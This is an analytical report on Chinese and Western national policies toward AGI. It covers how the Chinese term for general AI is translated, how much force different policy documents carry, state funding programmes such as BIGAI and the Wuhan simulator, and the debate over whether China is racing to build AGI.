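# National policy positions on AGI development and safety in China and Western countries

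## What governments mean by AGI and which documents bind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a person can do. China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have policies that bear on it, including research funding, safety rules, examinations of new models, restrictions on chip sales and negotiations with one another. Comparing these policies takes care because the same phrase can mean different things in Beijing and in Washington, and an official-sounding title does not show whether a document is binding.

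### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), loosely defined it in an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat as an agent's ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. They added that people differ in ability and that "general" intelligence is itself hard to define. Superintelligence is a stronger term, for AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have their own definitions of superintelligence, but that the term typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

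A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models qualify changes as AI improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators find it useful because developers can estimate it before training a model, though it does not measure the model's ability. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the publisher cannot recall downloaded copies. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

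At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. These systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Whether these systems already count as AGI depends on whose definition is used. The University of Hong Kong glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* quotes a February 2026 press report about a Nature article arguing that AGI already exists.

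### One Chinese term, two English ones

The Chinese policy term is 通用人工智能. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "in common use", so a translator can write either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". English readers will take the first to mean an attempt to build human-level machines and the second to mean something like an ordinary chatbot.

Hannas and Chang think the question is a distraction. In their account, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and a colleague, Pei Wang, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel later preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI". Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The abstract of *From Foundation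 Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is more careful. Its commentary *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) covers the state plan for 2026–2030, which mentions exploring paths towards 通用人工智能, and cautions that the Chinese words do not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI". CSET's translators go further. In a note to their English version of Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from a state-run news outlet, they explain that they chose "general purpose AI" because, in their view, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. Hannas and Chang's earlier CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, also uses "General Purpose AI", so CSET has published both readings of the term.

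Part of the disagreement is about what the English term "AGI" means. A broadly capable system falls short of AGI if the term means a machine that thinks as people do, but there is no sharp line between the two if it means a machine that can do what people do.

The interview fits the translators' rule badly, because it describes something well beyond a general-purpose chatbot. Yuan's subject is Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu sets three conditions for general AI: it must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from values instead of following data passively. His proposed test is inspired by developmental tests for human infants. But Zhu does not speak for the Chinese state. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *What is AGI*, Chinese academics and companies often hold quite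 different ideas of AGI, sometimes within one firm, while official statements remain cautious and contain little about the concept.

China's first national AI strategy, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), was issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The disputed term, 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"), occurs once in the Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). It appears in the last item of a list of research topics in a box on basic theory: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or word for word, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

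Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the phrase as a reference to AGI and takes it, together with the plan's call for AI with strong powers of generalisation, as proof that general intelligence was a core research target from the outset. The article later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, but its own quotation contradicts this. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)*, the standard kind of source for English readers, translates the phrase as "common AI".

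The rest of the plan supports the DigiChina reading. It uses 通用 for high-end general-purpose chips, common software and, in the same box, general computing paradigms in swarm intelligence, none of which concern human-level minds. The plan does contain a human-level ambition, but for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", in which people and machines work together and whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The single phrase is weak evidence that China set out to build AGI in 2017.

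Each later document has to be interpreted separately in the same way. A text that prints "AGI" beside the Chinese term, or sets human ability as its standard, supports the reading "artificial general intelligence". Where officials contrast 通用 models with industry-specific ones, as the industry ministry did at a meeting in June 2025, "general-purpose" is the natural translation.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

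On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, which Giella quotes, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition covers even a program that recommends films, so a US document with "Super Intelligence" in its title may not be about superintelligence. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the order as a terminology challenge for people who run AI compliance programmes.

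The change applies only to non-statutory documents, and Dickey notes that existing legal definitions stand for now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Those 60 days ended in late November, but Giella was still quoting the borrowed definition on 6 December.

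Usage is inconsistent for now. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, describes it as an effort on Super Intelligence but later uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has directed state agencies to keep using "AI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, says Congress will reserve "SI" for a frontier language model at or near real superintelligence. The order writes "Super Intelligence" and the industry usually writes "superintelligence", but reporters mix the forms, so spelling helps only a little in telling which meaning is intended.

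The phrase "Super Intelligence" has also entered diplomacy. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at their September summit to use it. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) is therefore about AI in general. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, still uses "superintelligence" in the older sense when he warns that people could not keep control of it. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence and an Energy Department that funds "Super Intelligence" for science may mean quite different machines.

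### How much force each text carries

Official texts also differ in what they oblige anyone to do. The table ranks the main kinds within each system, strongest first.

| Rank | China | Western governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party leadership statements set the line for every body below | Statutes bind governments and companies until the legislature changes them |
| 2 | Five-Year Plans steer budgets, official incentives and regulation | Executive orders (US only) bind federal agencies until a president revokes them |
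| 3 | State Council opinions instruct ministries and provinces | Agency rules bind companies, within powers that a statute grants |
| 4 | Ministry rules tell companies what they must do | Speeches signal intentions |
| 5 | Local measures apply in one city or province | Advisers' reports recommend |

The rows do not match across the columns because the Chinese ranking follows political authority and the Western one follows mostly legal authority. For example, a speech by Xi belongs at the top of the Chinese ranking, while a speech by an American official belongs near the bottom of the Western one.

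Shared wording gives some evidence of how the Chinese hierarchy works. In April 2025 Xi spoke about AI risk to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Concordia AI reads the language on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the March 2026 Five-Year Plan as closely mirroring those remarks. The plan also draws on a lower-ranking document. Many of its formulations repeat, nearly verbatim, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the 2025 opinion behind AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society. A higher-ranking document therefore need not contain newer content, but it gives more officials reason to act.

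A State Council plan works through government officials. In the covering notice to its 2017 AI plan, the State Council told provincial governments and ministries to "carefully implement" it. The plan puts a coordinating office in the Ministry of Science and Technology and requires annual and mid-term evaluations. The plan itself sets no penalties for companies that ignore it. In practice, Chinese developers deal with ministry rules, such as the requirements to register algorithms and pass security assessments.

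Local governments have often used the term 通用人工智能 more freely than the central government. Beijing's 2023 municipal measures called for new paths towards it, and Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of a general AI competition who settled there. A count of Chinese documents that mention the term is therefore of little use if it gives a provincial subsidy the same weight as a Five-Year Plan.

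China also has statutes. Its legislature added AI safety language to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but in March 2026 Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

A US executive order resembles a law in form but cannot change a statute, and it may not outlast the president who signed it. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) explains that an order has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the authority under which the president acts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies immediately on returning to office. An agency rule can constrain a company more directly, because executive orders are addressed mainly to agencies. The European Union's AI Act is legislation, like a US statute.

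Speeches deserve some attention even though they rank fourth. Trump called AI "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September, and by the end of the month every federal agency had been told to use the same term.

Proposals cause the worst mistakes because they look like policy. An "Artificial Intelligence Law" with a version number, written by scholars in a research project of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, came out in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) describes it as an unofficial scholars' draft, but a reader who saw only the title could easily conclude that China had legislated. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders "declared" AI a national emergency in early December 2026 and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A president who declares a national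 emergency gains special legal powers, but a senator's declaration has no legal effect unless Congress acts.

Because of these distinctions, the common contrast between Western restraint and Chinese promotion of AGI should be tested on texts of comparable force. Sanders's ban and the Five-Year Plan's half-sentence on 通用人工智能 (AGI) fit the contrast, but the ban is a proposal, while the plan ranks near the top of China's system. A fairer match for the plan is the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Three months before that order, China's industry minister told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". Zhu complains of the opposite cliché, that Americans pursue AGI while China gets on with AI Plus.

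## How the Chinese state promotes general AI

China's central government has included a few short phrases about general AI in its policies. Ministries, city governments and research institutes then built far more detailed programmes around those phrases, sometimes with a different idea of what general AI is.

### The central plans and Beijing's measures

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) was mainly a plan for building an industry, and it names general AI once, in a list of research topics. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Its "1 + N" scheme for research combined one new national megaproject on basic theory and shared technologies with existing state programmes, such as those on chips, brain science and high-performance computing, which would take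 on AI work. The industry ministry followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*.

Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, finds that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mentioned general systems, even as Chinese interest in companies such as OpenAI grew. But in late April 2023, at its quarterly meeting on the economy, the 24-member Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an innovation ecosystem around it and guard against risks. Heide identifies this as the first Politburo readout to promote general AI. Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, translated the term as "AGI". The state-run Economic Daily quoted the Politburo's sentence and described general AI as having "universality, autonomy, creativity,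 and learning capability". The chatbots of 2023 fell well short of this description, though it does not use human ability as the standard.

Beijing's city government added practical detail within weeks, issuing 21 measures on general AI on 23 May, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). A week later it announced them at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference covered in China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). Computing power came first, and Jiang reported that the draft had already offered AI companies state-funded computing. Heide describes a "compute partnership" in which Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a city supercomputing centre would pool and subsidise capacity, apparently with priority for local teams building large models. The city also planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin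 and Hebei, and it started a data partnership with nine founding members.

The measures include jobs for the language models of the time, such as customer support in finance, enquiries at government offices and medical guidance. The English version (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) uses "AGI" throughout, even for these jobs, which makes the measures look like a programme to build AGI. The eleventh measure goes further and supports new theory, general-purpose agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI. Embodied AI learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, usually through a robot or a virtual character. Brain-inspired AI copies features of how the brain stores and processes information.

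The measures are part of a broader three-year plan, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023). Jin (2023) reported in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* that the city wanted its core AI industries to grow by 10 percent a year and reach 300 billion yuan by 2025. Officials then used the 2023 measures as a basis for the next local plan, which CSET published in English as *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024).

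In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council called for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The paragraph on research supports "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures but does not mention general AI. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the term did not appear in any major national policy document between the Politburo's statement in 2023 and the new Five-Year Plan in March 2026.

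The 15th Five-Year Plan returned to general AI in a chapter on computing, algorithms and data. The chapter lists technologies including agents and embodied AI, then calls for active exploration of paths towards general AI. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), considers this the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. She notes that the government's 2026 work report left the subject out, and infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal.

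A second passage lists frontier science projects, and its entry on brain research includes building a brain-inspired general intelligence system. This is more concrete than exploring paths, since it names something to build. The AI entry in the same list covers chips, software, model architectures and interpretability, but does not mention general intelligence.

### From a planning phrase to money and computing

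Central plans work largely by showing officials and companies which efforts will be rewarded. *China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) treats the AI Plus adoption rates more as signals than as strictly enforced targets. Ministries and local governments write the more detailed plans. Shanghai, for instance, has issued an action plan for embodied AI under the AI Plus framework (Kong and Li, 2026, *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*).

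Targets can also lead to waste. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet their digital targets, often without considering demand or power grid capacity. The new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where computing capacity goes and continues work on a national network that sends computing jobs to underused centres. Kong and Li still list overcapacity among the risks.

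One way the Chinese state funds AI is through guidance funds, in which a government puts up part of the capital, private investors add the rest, and managers invest it in favoured sectors. In 2017 the State Council proposed this kind of arrangement, using public money to draw private capital into AI projects. In 2025 it also called for "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return, and for ways to share those investors' losses. The State Council did not specify an amount in either proposal.

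The Chinese state promotes AI partly by subsidising computing. The Five-Year Plan encourages governments to buy computing services and lease capacity. Charles Sun, of the Yale School of Management, describes two further incentives in the DigiChina forum. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese-made AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, which also supports Beijing's aim of relying less on American chips.

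Companies respond to these incentives without direct orders. According to Sun, the model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because public contracts in practice already required this. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. This support does not depend on a company's interest in general AI. DeepSeek, whose chief executive says he wants to create AGI, can benefit from it just as a firm that sells customer-service software can.

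Most of the large sums in Chinese AI policy are forecasts or targets for the size of an industry. Of the amounts below, only the bank loans have been paid out.

| Amount | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 trillion yuan | AI-related industries in 2030 (State Council, 2017) | Target |
| Over 10 trillion yuan | AI-related output in 2030 (*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*) | Official projection, 2026 |
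| 300 billion yuan | Beijing's core AI industry in 2025 (Jin) | Target |
| Up to 500 billion yuan | Extra subsidies for chip companies (Arcesati, citing Bloomberg) | Reported plan |
| 3.63 trillion yuan | Loans to small and medium technology firms at the end of 2025 (DigiChina) | Lent, to technology firms of all kinds |

The planning agency's 2026 projection is the same as the target the State Council set nine years earlier. None of the five amounts is a budget for general AI, and adding them up would mix sales, subsidies and debt.

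### Chinese doubts about large language models

The official interest in embodied and brain-inspired AI is consistent with the views of many senior Chinese scientists, who do not expect large language models to produce general AI by themselves. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET report (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), collects these scientists' public statements.

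Chinese AI scientists disagree about how much to rely on large language models. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who founded Zhipu, expects models to keep improving as they get larger but thinks human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired and embodied systems that process several kinds of sensory input at once. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, says language models use computing power inefficiently and do not truly understand the physical world.

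Song-Chun Zhu, of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, rejects language models as a route to general AI. He compares China's achievements with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send brief signals at particular moments, roughly as brain cells do.

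CSET also looked for the same doubts in published research. It found 78 papers since 2021 that dealt with both general AI and language models, and rejected 15 as off topic. Of the remaining 63, it highlighted 24 as work on problems that keep language models from becoming general. These 24 are weaker evidence of a separate Chinese path than their number suggests, because they include papers on more efficient fine-tuning, better prompts and adapting models to specialist fields. Western researchers also do this kind of work to improve language models.

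The CSET team chose prominent people to quote, so their statements cannot show what share of Chinese AI researchers agrees. Several of these scientists also run institutes that depend on funding for alternatives to language models. Tang's doubts carry more weight because his own company builds language models. Some of the objections have become less convincing since January 2025. Zhu said that language models lacked mathematical reasoning, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. His objection that nobody can properly interpret language models remains more convincing.

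Government bodies have nonetheless adopted the idea of pursuing general AI by several routes. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways", and in 2025 the State Council used the term "multi-path". In April 2024 Beijing's Haidian District, home to 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI. More than 90 of those companies were developing large models at the time, so the district was adding embodied AI as a second route while keeping large models. Hannas and colleagues find that China generally does the same.

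### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The clearest institutional commitment to another route is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a non-profit research body. Zhu founded it in 2020 after 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology as BIGAI's supporters, with help from Peking and Tsinghua universities.

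CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. According to CSET, the institute has recruited about 30 leading scientists who studied at top American and British research universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes.

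BIGAI describes its method as "small data, big tasks". Zhu's side calls the language-model approach the reverse, big data for small tasks, because a model takes in a vast amount of text to predict the next word. BIGAI wants an agent to learn from few examples and handle open-ended tasks, as a child does, and it draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology. The agent learns from the results of its actions in a real or simulated setting. The developers build in the values that Zhu requires of general AI, which are supposed to give the agent reasons to explore.

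If it works, this approach should need less data than training on the whole internet. It also gives the developers a great deal of influence over the agent's values, and Hannas and his co-authors stress that in China those values include the Communist Party's priorities.

In November 2021, Beijing's city government announced a General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Park in Haidian, due for completion in 2024. In October 2022, BIGAI became host to a National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence, then the only one in the country, according to CSET.

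The institute's visible results are more modest than its mission. CSET found 39 papers with a BIGAI affiliation in its sample of Chinese research from 2018 to 2022, a respectable number for an institute that began work near the middle of that period. BIGAI's researchers also helped build a simulator of city life in Wuhan. Neither the papers nor the simulator shows that an agent trained on small data can match large language models across a wide range of tasks.

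### Wuhan as a test city

Wuhan, an industrial and university city, has two general AI projects that began separately. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, trace the first to May 2021, when CASIA, Huawei and the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. The platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses.

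The project runs on the Wuhan AI Computing Center, which opened the same month with a capacity of 100 petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. By September 2024 the centre had reached 400 petaflops, little more than 1 percent of the 30,000 that forecasters expected for the whole city in 2025. The centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other kinds of data that CASIA and Huawei developed with a local institute. The developers say its third version has 100 billion parameters. By September 2024 the centre was reportedly serving 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications.

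The second project is closer to Zhu's ideas. In November 2022 Peking University opened an AI institute in the East Lake zone with Zhu as chief scientist. CSET describes it as a joint venture with the city government. The institute's task was to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which artificial agents live, interact and respond to events.

Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that the simulator could hold millions of virtual people. The builders give the agents values, combine data from many sources and place the agents in a realistic three-dimensional setting. Officials could then test a policy on the virtual population and see its long-term effects before applying it to the real one. Version 1.0 existed by October 2024. Zhu's list of uses included managing very large cities, early warning and monitoring the movement of people.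 Hannas, Chang and Chou see this as a design for "total management" of society. Zhu's list makes their worry understandable, though the simulator's capabilities do not establish how a city government would use it.

The developers also see the simulator as a route to AGI. An agent that acts among other agents has to deal directly with goals, conflicts and consequences, while a model trained on stored text only processes descriptions of them. Real services in the city would give the system more experience. The developers envision a cycle in which wider use makes the system more general, which in turn leads to wider use.

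The evidence for that loop is thin so far. The published figures cover customers, applications and computing capacity, and they come largely from local authorities and the Chinese press. A company that uses the computing centre to inspect products counts as a customer even if its work does not make any model more general. To test the idea, researchers would have to compare systems with and without the Wuhan experience on tasks new to both.

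Hannas, Chang and Chou also present Wuhan as the first stage of a national rollout. They quote a slogan from the website of Wuhan AI Research, the local institute behind Zidong Taichu, about starting in Wuhan, spreading through the province and serving the whole country. The slogan is evidence of one institute's ambition, not of a State Council decision. To show that the state backs the simulator, they cite a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. In the passage they quote, the foundation seeks realistic simulations with many agents but does not mention Wuhan or the simulator. This shows only that the state wants to fund this kind of research. The city government's part in the institute is better evidence of official support.

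### What Chinese researchers published from 2018 to 2022

In *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET examined papers from the five years after the 2017 plan to see whether scientists were doing the work proposed in plans and on institute websites.

The researchers first listed abilities that they thought a general AI would need and that existing systems lacked. They sorted these into a dozen categories, including memory, perception, embodiment, reasoning and awareness. They then searched in Chinese and English and found about 500 papers. To choose the most interesting ones, they scored each paper, counting an expert's opinion for two points and journal rank, funding source, citations and downloads for one point each. When a paper had three points or more, they looked for further work by the same authors. After more searches by scientist, institute, conference and funding code, and several rounds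 of pruning, they had 850 papers.

The collection has more than 2,000 authors. Peking University appears on 153 papers, CASIA on 152, Tsinghua University on 139 and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 104. CSET adds BIGAI's 39 and concludes that these five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or about 70 percent of the total. That figure is probably too high because it sums the five counts, so a paper with authors from both Peking University and BIGAI is counted twice. Beijing still clearly leads. Foreign partners appear less often, with American institutions on 66 papers and British ones on 18.

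CSET concludes that China's work towards general AI is genuine and that others should take it seriously. The 850 papers show that Chinese scientists were working on every ability on the list, but they are weaker evidence that those scientists were trying to build AGI. Perception, reinforcement learning and pattern recognition are ordinary branches of AI research, and a team that improves a robot's vision may simply be trying to build a better robot. Only 61 papers, about 7 percent, fell into the category for work on AGI itself.

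The study also does not compare China with any other country. A search of American papers using the same terms might well have found more, so the study cannot show whether China's research leans towards general AI more than other countries' research does. It cannot show what share of Chinese AI research leans that way either, because the team deliberately left out thousands of routine papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and face recognition.

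CSET acknowledges several other limits. Outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection. The team could not read Chinese theses, which may contain more relevant work than the journals, and strategically important research may never be published. The study also assumes that modelling human cognition is the way to general AI. Language models were a minor category in the search, and the study period ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT was turning Chinese companies and officials towards these models.

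## Whether China is racing to build AGI

China is in the race that worries Washington only if its leaders expect AGI soon and are willing to give up other aims to get it before the United States does. A government can fund research on general AI for decades without racing anyone. The claim that China is racing is therefore stronger than the claim that Chinese companies want to build AGI, or that the state helps them, but people who argue about China often treat all three as one. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* is a useful exception. It stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about policymakers, laboratories and investors in turn, so a reader can agree with the believer about the laboratories and with the sceptic about the policymakers.

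### The case for a state-directed effort

In his Jamestown Foundation article, Matthew Johnson presents AGI as a central aim of the Party and argues that AI Plus, with its adoption targets, is consistent with that aim. He thinks frontier research and widespread deployment support each other, because deployment earns money and political support while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put the results to use at scale. If he is right, an AGI strategy would be hard to distinguish from a plan to deploy applications such as factory robots and phone assistants.

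Johnson also points to new institutions and programmes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai called for work on embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI. That same month, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Hannas and Chang reach a similar view by treating the Chinese and English terms for AGI as equivalent, and told Kuo that both countries are talking about the same endgame.

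A problem with Johnson's argument is that almost any evidence can be made to fit it. He counts official mentions of general AI in his favour, but when Xi gave a speech on AI in 2018 without using the term, Johnson wrote that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions anyway. He credits the AI Plus opinions, which never mention general AI, with making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. A government that only wanted useful AI everywhere would probably have written much the same thing. He also treats a statement by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party-state believes, which assumes the state direction he is trying to prove.

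### The case that Beijing has other priorities

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke take the opposite view in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. At the time of writing in 2025, China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a large investment like the Manhattan Project. They also point to reforms that promised private firms more protection and looser state control, which seems inconsistent with preparing for a state-run crash programme.

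They think the real race is among American companies, which cite the Chinese threat when they lobby against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which covers that lobbying. The companies have a motive to exaggerate, but that does not make their claim false.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Moonshot, for instance, trains a model to work with four-bit numbers, which use less memory than the usual formats and let the model run on cheaper hardware. Many Chinese developers give their models away and sell services around them. Others build robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones with assistants that operate apps for the user.

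But a laboratory that badly wanted AGI and could not buy enough chips would also work on efficiency. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity and partly to policy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity. The distinction matters for forecasts because a larger chip supply could lead Chinese developers to race for AGI if a shortage is all that holds them back, whereas a government that prefers deployment would use the extra chips for more deployment.

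### What the companies want

Many of China's leading AI companies say they want AGI. Kyle Chan, who doubts that Beijing is racing to build it, collects their statements in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. Moonshot's founder has said he chose the name because reaching AGI was his moonshot. The heads of Zhipu and MiniMax also describe AGI as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), goes furthest, calling AGI a certainty and predicting that AI will move on to superintelligence that improves itself.

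Brookings says China's AI industry seldom discusses AGI and names only Liang and Wu as exceptions, but that list now looks too short. Chinese executives have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zhipu's chief executive gave one such interview just before the company went public. She still takes the ambition seriously, because founders, academics and scientists at state-backed institutes describe similar routes to AGI.

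The most detailed evidence concerns DeepSeek, but its origin is uncertain. In July 2026, a purported transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors spread online. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), had not verified the posts but said DeepSeek paused a new fundraising round partly because the posts frustrated Liang. In extracts translated by The Low Down, Liang says that DeepSeek builds each model first to be useful to its own researchers, who can then develop the next one faster. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that the company once considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them.

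Liang's general aim was also reported separately from the leak. Weeks before the transcript appeared, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly told investors at the meeting that he was committed to AGI.

Chinese developers are also working on self-improving AI, which many American researchers regard as the key step towards AGI. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". According to Qian, MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code, but the company did not present this as a step towards self-improvement. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks Chinese firms care more about AGI and self-improvement than most observers believe.

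This is strong evidence for Johnson's claims about what the companies want, but much weaker evidence for his claims about who directs them, because American companies talk about AGI just as openly without a government plan behind them.

### How far the state backs them

The central government's documents fairly strongly support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, but general intelligence comes up in only two passages. Neither passage sets a deadline or a budget, whereas AI adoption has percentage targets for 2027 and 2030.

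Since The Wire China published its article, however, the plan has added a commitment to explore paths towards general AI. Qian notes that the plan lists this separately from general-purpose large models, so "general-purpose AI" is now a less plausible translation than it was in 2017.

After the Politburo promoted general AI in 2023, the Party newspaper People's Daily explained the term in a passage that Chan quotes. The passage calls general AI "strong AI", which can generalise as people do. This is a human standard, although the example given, a system that combines text, pictures and speech, now sounds modest. Chan plays down the Politburo's mention by reading the passage as a description of ordinary general-purpose AI, but the human standard in it weakens his case.

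State research programmes moderately support Johnson's view. BIGAI's declared purpose is AGI, and public bodies back it. Chan also cites an institute in Chongqing and a new centre at the University of Science and Technology of China. These are real commitments, but a state can fund several research institutes without organising its economy around their success.

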